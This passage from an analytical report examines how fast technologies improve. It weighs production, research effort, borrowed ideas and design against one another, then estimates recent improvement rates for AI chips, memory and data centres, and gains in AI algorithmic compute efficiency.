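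Production and research are also hard to separate after a product reaches the market. A company that expects to make more of something has a stronger reason to pay for research on making it cheaply. Lafond and colleagues cite Sinclair and colleagues' study of chemical products, which found that cost followed production most closely where the company had run research projects on the manufacturing process. In an experience curve for those products, savings that came from the laboratory would appear to come from production.

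### Patent numbers as a measure of effort

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* found that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates across 1,757 domains. For instance, network management has 64,666 patents and an estimated logarithmic rate of 2.29, while a domain of enzyme reactions has 59,221 patents and a rate of 0.056. If effort were the main reason for fast improvement, we might expect a stronger relationship between patent counts and improvement rates.

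Singh, Triulzi and Magee infer that ideas from other technologies and from science matter much more to how fast a technology improves than effort within its domain. Their test can't support that conclusion, because it uses rates estimated from patent centrality, which they adjusted for the size of each patent's class. They acknowledge that this adjustment rules out any effect of class size on an individual patent's score, but argue that an effect could still appear in their domains, which combine two classification systems. Even so, if extra research improved a technology without making its patents more central, the technology's estimated rate would not change.

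Benson and Magee provide a fairer test. They found a correlation of 0.38 between patent numbers and measured improvement rates, so patent numbers account for about 14% of the variation, seven times the share in the larger study. With only 28 domains, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from almost nothing to about 44%. Effort could therefore be a minor influence or one of the main ones.

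Patent counts are also a poor measure of effort. In the larger study, candles have 124 patents and semiconductor devices have 233,828, partly because semiconductor devices include far more kinds of product. A domain's total doesn't show how much work went into improving any one kind.

A more basic problem is that the total number of patents measures the level of effort, whereas k = a + αg depends on its growth. In the theory, a young field with 1,000 patents that doubles its total every three years has an advantage over an old field with 100,000 that adds few each year. A test of effort should therefore compare improvement rates with the growth of cumulative patents or, better, of research spending. Magee and colleagues found that performance rose exponentially even where patenting did not, which suggests that growth in effort wouldn't explain everything either.

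### Chips and their growing number of researchers

A steady rate of improvement can require a large increase in research effort, as it did for chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, so progress per researcher fell by the same factor. An 18-fold increase over about four decades means the number of researchers grew by roughly 7% a year.

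This is compatible with a weak correlation between patents and improvement rates, because Bloom and colleagues followed one technology over time, while the patent studies compared different technologies. Chip makers may have needed ever more researchers to keep improving chips at the same rate, even though the same number of researchers working on engines would have achieved much less.

Growth in the number of researchers also seems too slow to explain the pace of chip improvement alone. In McNerney and colleagues' model, with γ at 1, α can't be higher than 1. If each researcher ran a fixed number of trials a year, 7% growth in trials would improve performance by at most 7% a year, whereas doubling every two years requires about 41% a year. Better software may have let each researcher test more designs. Physical scaling would also have magnified the gains from smaller transistors, and ideas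 from materials science and optics probably helped. Low coupling could be part of the explanation, but the gap alone doesn't show how large a part.

### Borrowed ideas

A technology can improve quickly on a small budget if other industries pay for the advances it uses, a benefit economists call a spillover. Patent centrality may partly reflect spillovers, because central patents build on a lot of earlier work. Benson and Magee note that about 90% of a patent's citations are typically to patents outside its own domain, so a technology could be borrowing a lot from other fields.

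The correlation between centrality and improvement rates doesn't show that borrowing ideas from other domains speeds improvement, because fast improvement may itself make patents central. Benson and Magee also tried a more direct measure of borrowing, the share of a domain's citations that go to other domains. The features they report as strongly correlated with the improvement rate are the importance and recency of a domain's patents and how quickly inventors use new knowledge. The absence of outside citations from that list counts somewhat against the spillover explanation, although the measure counts trivial and essential references equally.

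Design may affect borrowing too. In Basnet and Magee's model, technologies with low coupling absorb more ideas from the shared pool. A modular product could therefore have central patents because its engineers can easily use ideas from elsewhere. If so, adjusting for centrality before testing the effect of design would remove part of that effect.

In *Can knowledge reclassification accelerate technological innovation?*, Persoon (2026) looked for another sign that ideas are useful in more than one field. Patent offices sometimes add old patents to new categories. For example, a 1987 American patent on a protective face mask was originally in a category for protective clothing, and by 2016 it was also in one for devices that affect breathing.

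Persoon compared four editions of a database covering more than five million inventions filed between 1970 and 2019. Recent patents were more likely to change categories, and larger categories gained proportionally more old patents. From these patterns Persoon built a model in which existing patents in a category lead to new ones at a rate p, while reclassification brings in older patents at a rate r. In the long run, the category grows by a factor G each year, where

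(1 − 1/G)^(1 + r) = p/G

Without reclassification, r is 0 and G is 1 + p. For patents as a whole, Persoon estimated p at about 0.025 and r at about 0.4, counting a patent once for each category it belongs to. Those values give growth of a little over 7% a year, compared with 2.5% if r were 0. Measured growth was 7.9%, so the model fits well.

The model also implies that a category should grow faster if its patents belong to more categories on average. Persoon found this pattern in every broad area of technology except chemistry, where it appeared only after excluding a few categories with unusually high averages. The pattern remained after adjusting for category size.

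But "growth" here means an increase in the number of patents. Persoon did not measure performance, and a category can grow without any new invention when examiners add old patents to it. The study may help explain why inventors file more patents in some fields, so it is evidence about effort as much as about borrowed ideas. Persoon also cautions that the correlation isn't direct evidence of cause. An examiner may look more closely at a category because it is growing.

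### Checks to make before crediting design

Technologies should be compared at equal growth in effort. Suppose products A and B both improve by 10% a year, while cumulative production grows by 40% a year for A and 20% for B. If production explains all the improvement, each doubling of cumulative production cuts A's cost by 18% and B's by 30%, even though both improve at the same yearly rate. The comparison could still mislead if B benefits more from outside research, so an analyst should also compare research budgets and ask engineers where the main advances came from. Parts of the same product, such as the panels and permits in a solar installation, are often easier to compare.

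A sudden change in production can help separate learning from the time trend. Wars, trade bans, factory fires and the abrupt end of a subsidy are all useful, provided that the technology's own progress did not cause them. A drop in sales because customers lost interest in a stagnant product would not help, because the lack of progress caused the drop. In the worked example at the start of this section, suppose growth in cumulative production falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Then k stays at 0.10 if time explains all of the improvement, and falls to 0.02 if production does.

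Changes in research spending are harder to interpret. If spending grows and the improvement rate stays constant, as happened with chips, the extra money may have been essential or it may have had no effect. AI poses the same problem, because its budgets have grown quickly throughout its recent progress. A freeze or cut in spending is more informative, but its effects may take several years to appear, since today's products may depend on research funded long before. If the improvement rate still hasn't fallen by then, neither the size of the budget nor its growth can be the whole explanation. Design is then a more likely explanation, but borrowed ideas can't be ruled out without tracing where the improvements came from.

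## AI hardware: chips, memory, networks and data centres

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of charts from the research institute Epoch AI. Part of that growth comes from customers buying more chips, so the hardware itself has improved more slowly.

Training or running a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, and an AI chip does huge numbers of these operations at once. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the chip in the same package and hold the model's weights. Fast links join chips into servers, and networks join servers into data centres.

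### Measured rates for AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more arithmetic each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate covers 24 chips, weights each by how much customers spent on it, and uses constant 2025 dollars. Epoch measures a chip's performance as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so using shorter numbers does not by itself raise the measured performance.

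Compute per dollar for AI chips is growing at almost exactly the long-run rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts that rate at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades.

The close match is partly luck. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. The record covers only twelve quarters and one big change of generation, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a slower trend, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growing 32% a year. A range of 30% to 50% is safer than either figure alone.

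Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheap beside Nvidia's. This probably has little effect on the trend in arithmetic per dollar. In the same data, Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025 gave 2.9 times as much arithmetic per dollar as its H100 in early 2023, an increase of about 47% a year.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, with specifications for 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025. The table shows its results beside Epoch AI's figure. Bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move each second.

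| Metric | Chips and period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per dollar, adjusted for precision | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | 49% |
| 16-bit arithmetic per dollar | Nvidia, 2007–2025 | 41% |
| 16-bit arithmetic per watt | Best Nvidia chip each year, 2007–2025 | 55% |
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip | Nvidia, 2007–2025 | 62% |
| Memory capacity per chip | Nvidia, 2007–2025 | 23% |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | Nvidia, 2007–2025 | 23% |
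| Memory bandwidth per dollar of chip price | Nvidia, 2007–2025 | 8% |

The per-chip rates overstate the technology's improvement, because the price of a chip also rose by about 15% a year. The 16-bit rates also include a one-off jump, because Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016 and Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. This is a milder form of the fault they criticise in "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's progress that mixes 16-bit and 4-bit numbers, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

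Estimates of how fast energy efficiency is improving also differ. Epoch AI's overview says arithmetic per watt improves by about 40% a year, but it gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29%. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a doubling time of two years, which is consistent with 40%. The overview also reports that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, which works out to 32% a year. The true rate is therefore probably between 30% and 40%.

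Chip-to-chip bandwidth has the poorest data. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave no growth rate for it. Nvidia's link carried 600 gigabytes a second on the A100 and 900 on the H100 two years later, according to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. That is growth of 22% a year, but it is calculated from only two data points. The standard link between a chip and the rest of its server went from 32 to 128 gigabytes a second between 2011 and 2023, or 12% a year.

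These figures all come from specification sheets. Tests of real speed would be more relevant to a buyer, but their results reflect software as well as hardware. The Decoder reported that Nvidia doubled its throughput on one industry benchmark by improving the software alone.

### Which gains can continue

Smaller transistors are the oldest source of progress. Between 2012 and 2025, manufacturers of AI chips moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one, and *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) notes that each new process brings less improvement than the last. Manufacturers can keep shrinking transistors, but each step takes more research. Estimates of progress that exclude gains from shorter number formats and specialised circuits range from about 20% a year in raw operations per second, in Epoch AI's hardware database, to 35% in its 2023 report.

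Lower numerical precision has made AI chips much faster, but the gains from it have almost run out. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so they can use shorter numbers, which need less circuitry and memory. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. The usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip about eight times as fast. That adds about 26% a year over the nine years from 2015 to 2024, when Nvidia's chips gained native 4-bit arithmetic. Only two more halvings are possible, because they would leave a single bit. Epoch AI concludes that chip makers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

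Each type of specialised circuit gives a large one-time gain. In 2017, Nvidia added "tensor cores", each of which multiplies two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and adds a third, doing 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. According to Epoch AI, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. The shorter numbers account for a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about four for the circuits and related changes.

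A designer can't add the same circuit twice, but can make a chip more specialised by giving something up. Nvidia's newest chips have few circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientists use. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeno, runs models but can't train them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* explains. On one model with a trillion weights, Jalapeno did 1.5 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB300, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Says Its Jalapeno Chip Beats Nvidia GB300*. Each step like this narrows what the chip can do, so fewer such steps remain.

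Packaging joins several pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large pieces because a single piece was already close to the largest area that chip-printing equipment can handle. Combining two pieces can double the performance of a "chip", but it uses twice the silicon. The gain per dollar is much smaller and comes mainly from lower waste, since small pieces are less likely to contain a defect. Makers can keep building larger packages, but this should raise performance per chip more than performance per dollar.

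### When memory is the bottleneck

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read from memory every weight the model uses. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes 0.07 milliseconds. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would cut the total time by less than 0.2%.

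Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, which cuts the pass to 15 milliseconds. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the reading time. Shorter numbers have therefore eased the memory bottleneck as well as speeding up arithmetic, and both benefits end when the numbers can't get any shorter.

Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In this example, with about 300 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. But each conversation takes up memory, so memory capacity limits how many users the chip can serve at once. According to GMI Cloud, Nvidia found that the H200 ran a 70-billion-weight model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The H200's bandwidth is only 43% higher, so its larger memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, probably explains much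 of the remaining speedup.

Other work depends more on arithmetic. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a model processes all the tokens of a user's prompt together, much as it does in training, so the speed of arithmetic often limits how fast it can do this.

Suppose a job spends 80 milliseconds on arithmetic and 20 on reading memory, one after the other. If the hardware improves at the rates for Nvidia's chips, arithmetic speed rises by 62% a year and memory bandwidth by 23%.

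| Year | Arithmetic | Memory | Total | Memory's share | Speed gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 ms | 20 ms | 100 ms | 20% | 52% |
| 5 | 7.2 ms | 7.1 ms | 14.3 ms | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.6 ms | 2.5 ms | 3.2 ms | 80% | 29% |

The yearly gain shrinks towards 23%, even though each part keeps improving as fast as before. If the first year's 52% gain continued for ten years, the job would run 67 times as fast, but the actual figure would be 32. Real chips do much of their reading and arithmetic at the same time, which makes the drop in the yearly gain more abrupt. If the two overlapped perfectly, speed would grow by 62% a year for about five years and by 23% a year after that.

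The cost of making chips shows the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share spent on the silicon that does the arithmetic stayed near 13%. Allowing only for uncertainty in the cost of memory, the range for memory's share is 48% to 56% in early 2024 and 60% to 67% at the end of 2025. If every component's cost is off in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%, which overlap. Part of the increase comes from designers putting more memory on each chip.

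Ma and Patterson report that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also became more expensive from 2023 to 2025, with the price per gigabyte and the price per unit of bandwidth both rising by 35%. Bandwidth per dollar therefore fell by about 14% a year. Over a similar period, the price of a gigabyte of ordinary memory fell by nearly half. Ma and Patterson attribute the difference to the difficulty of making and packaging taller HBM stacks. But quadrupling the capacity of a single ordinary memory chip, which used to take three to six years, now takes more than ten.

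Two start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid the bottleneck by filling their chips with very fast built-in memory. According to Ma and Patterson, language models became too large for it, and both companies later had to add ordinary memory. Ma and Patterson's proposals include stacks of flash, the storage used in phones, which would hold ten times as much as HBM. Flash wears out when written to repeatedly, but it could store a finished model's weights, which rarely change. They also suggest placing processors closer to the memory, which would deliver two to five times the bandwidth per watt.

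### From chip design to building sites

The checklist of design features gives different answers for different layers of AI hardware.

| Layer | Coupling | Unit size | Customization | Time to try a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Fairly low, but heat adds to it | One chip, costing tens of thousands of dollars | Little | One to two years between major designs |
| HBM | High, and rising | One stack of memory chips | Growing | One to three years between generations |
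| Packaging | High, since memory, silicon and heat interact | One package, but a large production line | Some for each design | Slow, because a new line must pass long tests |
| Fabrication | High | A plant, with machines weighing up to about 150 tonnes | Little for the machines, more for each process | Years for a new process |
| Data centres and power | Moderate | Up to a gigawatt | High, because sites and power grids differ | About two years for a gigawatt site |

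These ratings are judgements made knowing that chips have improved quickly, so they have the same weakness as Malhotra and Schmidt's grid. They are also of little use for estimating how fast construction improves. Measuring that would require a long series of costs for comparable sites. A data centre contains thousands of identical servers, so it may improve more like a solar farm than a nuclear plant of the same power.

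Chip design scores well because designers can repeat a tested block many times. Whitney attributed this to the blocks exchanging very little power, but this is less true now. The rated power of Nvidia's best data-centre chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, and stacking memory on top of processors would make the heat even harder to remove.

HBM is becoming more tightly coupled to the chip it serves. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the newest generation, HBM4, is moving towards a bottom layer designed for each customer's chip, so memory and chip companies have to design it together. This makes it harder to buy memory as a standard product, but it may still be worthwhile because it gives engineers a second way to improve the slowest component. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting processing into that bottom layer would cut power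 use by a factor of two to three but leave bandwidth unchanged.

Whole systems seem to have improved more slowly than chips. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost and power needs both doubled each year. Performance per dollar and per watt therefore improved by roughly 25% a year, though this estimate is based on rounded figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes the growth of training compute mainly to larger machines, the biggest of which have more than 100,000 chips.

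### The next few years

Shortages may matter more than designs in the short run. Packaging and HBM, rather than the silicon for arithmetic, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of that year's HBM. Little is left to divert from other products, so further growth has to come from new memory factories. HBM prices jumped in early 2026, after Epoch AI's series on performance per dollar ends, so the 2026 figures may well fall below 49%.

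AI can now help design chips. ICT Business reports that OpenAI used its own models to shorten the work on the Jalapeno chip. Faster design will help least where memory or packaging limits production, unless engineers also use AI to improve memory and packaging.

Electricity limits how many chips companies can run. Arithmetic per watt and arithmetic per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so power use rises roughly in proportion to spending on chips. If the trend Epoch AI measured continues, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. Companies have to start work on such sites years ahead, which makes the near future easier to predict. The largest data centre known in November 2026 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects one of Meta's to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

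Researchers disagree about how much memory will limit AI. Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth to keep widening. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both increases include purchases of additional chips, but agent capacity per unit of arithmetic capacity still rose 77%.

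The two views can be reconciled. Companies can get around a memory bottleneck for a while by paying for more HBM on each chip and linking more chips together, and memory's rising share of component costs suggests that they are doing so. But one year of fast growth doesn't show that they can sustain this, particularly while HBM prices are rising.

The right rate for a forecast therefore depends on the work. For training and for reading long prompts, it is reasonable to expect arithmetic per dollar to grow by 30% to 50% a year, with no further large gain from lower precision. For generating text, memory bandwidth per dollar of chip price is a better guide, and over the long run it has improved by only about 8% a year. Better software and new kinds of memory could raise that rate considerably, but the trend in arithmetic is no reason to assume they will.

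## AI algorithms: efficiency gains and what they depend on

Researchers usually measure progress in AI algorithms as compute efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance. Suppose training a model to a certain score took 10²¹ operations (single additions or multiplications) in 2022, and a new method reached the same score with 10²⁰ in 2024. Compute efficiency then rose tenfold in two years, or by a factor of 3.2 a year.

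Early estimates came from image recognition. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is a factor of 1.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports two later results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition score halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. These halving times equal yearly factors of 2.5 for images and 2.7 for language (interval 1.8 to 6.3).

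The range of 2 to 6 times a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a 2024 study and closely matches Ho and colleagues' interval, so it probably describes models released before 2024. Later estimates are higher and less certain. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of about 6 times a year. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was 10 times a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Over five years, compute efficiency would grow by a factor of 32 at the low end of that interval and about 300 million at the high end.

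Ho attributes the uncertainty mainly to scarce data. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and models reach the top scores on most benchmarks too quickly for researchers to track progress over a long period. With so few models to compare, a single pair can imply an absurd rate of improvement. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 244 million in a year.

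### Choosing what to hold fixed

Published rates also differ because researchers measure different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. That is a factor of 2.55 a year, but in training time rather than the number of operations.

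METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, reports a nearly identical figure of 707, measured on fixed hardware. The number of operations fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or about 30-fold in total. The remaining factor of about 20 came from performing the operations faster, for instance by using 16-bit numbers. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a similar reduction in operations but puts the remaining factor at only about 2.5. That estimate depends on old prices and on a guess at how many passes GPT-2's training made through the text, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a few.

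A third estimate comes from costs. Andrej Karpathy calculated that training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026), a 600-fold fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests a possible breakdown: 6-fold from hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster code and 8-fold from better data. Byrnes chose these guesses to show that the total is plausible, but they illustrate how little of a fall in cost may be due to algorithms.

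The 700-fold and 600-fold figures are hard to reconcile. If software alone made training 700 times as fast, the cost should have fallen by a factor of thousands, because chips also got cheaper. The mismatch may be partly because the 700-fold figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, while Karpathy matched the largest version. Contestants have tuned the small model for two years, and some of their tricks may not help a larger one.

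A hardware rate and an algorithm rate can be combined safely only if they don't include the same gains. For example, a company that adopts 8-bit arithmetic when it buys chips that support it could count the speed-up as both hardware and algorithmic progress. Byrnes points out that gains from faster code are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

The highest rates come from measuring how little training compute later models need to match earlier ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identified the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. From 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that some of the starting models, such as Grok 3, had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could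 easily match them with less.

Followers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute, but which could be made only after BERT had been trained. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for estimating how soon a capability will spread, but misleading as a measure of how fast the leading developers' methods improve.

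*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models improve by a factor of about 3 a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It measures the cost of completing a benchmark rather than the cost per token, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but cost more overall by writing more tokens. METR points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score can be measured only for models that can reach it. If new models improve most when users spend heavily on each question, tracking the cost of an easy score will miss much of the progress.

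Another problem is that estimates based on published models often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own techniques produced differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry came to only 7.5-fold over the period it studied. Ho accepts that the assumption is false and that correcting it could make the 2024 study's estimated rate up to nine times slower.

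Even a large gain in compute efficiency may improve accuracy only modestly. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that halving the error rate on a fixed benchmark takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If algorithms become 2.55 times as efficient each year and nothing else changes, halving the error rate would take nearly five years.

### Which changes brought the gains

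Gundlach and colleagues tested individual changes to a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models. The researchers replaced one part at a time, retrained the network, and measured how much compute it needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

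| Newer method and the one it replaced | What the part does | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | ×1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how far to adjust each weight | ×1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Marks the order of the words | ×1.44 |
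| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Shapes the output of each unit | ×1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Simplifies the normalisation step | ×1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of adjustments during training | Less than ×1.05 |

These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined gain of 2.7 times.

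They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language network before transformers. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for data, how models split text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a network for each token, brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, almost 300 times as large.

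### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. They trained LSTMs and both kinds of transformer at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and found that the loss L followed

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the losses of the modern transformer and the LSTM equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments it rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at 4.4. The two transformers had nearly equal exponents, so the smaller changes made between them help about as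 much at any size.

The other change that matters more at scale is how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. Under Kaplan scaling, an influential 2020 rule, most of any extra compute went into the network. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the network about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Under Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 rule that replaced it, the developer would increase both about threefold. The two rules perform similarly at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger ones.

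Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. Moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total works out to 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, while a 22,000-fold gain over the same period would be 2.5-fold a year. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

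The 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of between 485 and 35,860 times, or a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 a year. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better. The experiments left out post-training and everything invented since 2023. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the transformer's advantage was already growing within the tested range.

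Scale dependence also means that the rate of improvement depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with ever more compute and invent nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at about twofold, which is a growth rate of zero.

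For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues list two rates from this work, 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. If companies stopped increasing their training budgets, the frontier rate would probably fall. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 10 to 100 achieves nothing.

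One counterargument is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might look for methods that make better use of small budgets. Past data can't show whether they would, because training budgets grew throughout the period.

Gains from better ordinary algorithms often depend on scale too. A simple way of sorting n items takes about n² steps and a good one about n·log₂(n), so the good one is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms, each for solving one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For problems with a million items, 30% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware,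 and for a billion items, 43% had. Fast progress in language models is therefore no evidence that algorithms in general improve quickly. Researchers may also study language models partly because the models have improved so much.

### Cheap trials and expensive ones

AI algorithms seem likely to improve quickly, judging by unit size and customization. Copying code costs nothing, and a new optimizer can work for many developers with little change. Code that makes a particular chip run faster needs more customization because engineers have to revise it when the hardware changes.

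Small trials are also cheap. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a model to a set loss in the least time on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) reports in *Expenditure horizon* that they cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in April 2026, over 82 successive records. Later in the contest, each further 1% cut in training time took around 16 hours of work. Two leading contributors said they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and that most of their time went on ideas that failed.

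The effort needed for each 1% cut in training time hardly changed as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In McNerney and colleagues' model, with γ at 1, halving the time would at least double the number of trials needed for the next 1% cut. The speedrun looks more like the alternative model, in which each trial multiplies the current cost by a random factor, so improvements don't become rarer as the cost falls. But METR's estimate of effort relies on two interviews and an AI model's reading of the code, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

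Much of the contest's rapid early progress came from borrowed ideas. In METR's earlier analysis of a 31-fold gain, techniques copied directly from elsewhere contributed 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3.0-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold. Each 1% gain took about eight times as much effort through invention as through copying. Because the early records relied on years of previous research, they don't show the normal return on a few hours' work.

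Improvements found in small trials don't always carry over to large models. Muon, an optimizer invented during the speedrun, did carry over, and developers later used it to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But according to Gundlach's analysis of the speedrun, the speedrun's founder expects some of the other tricks not to scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

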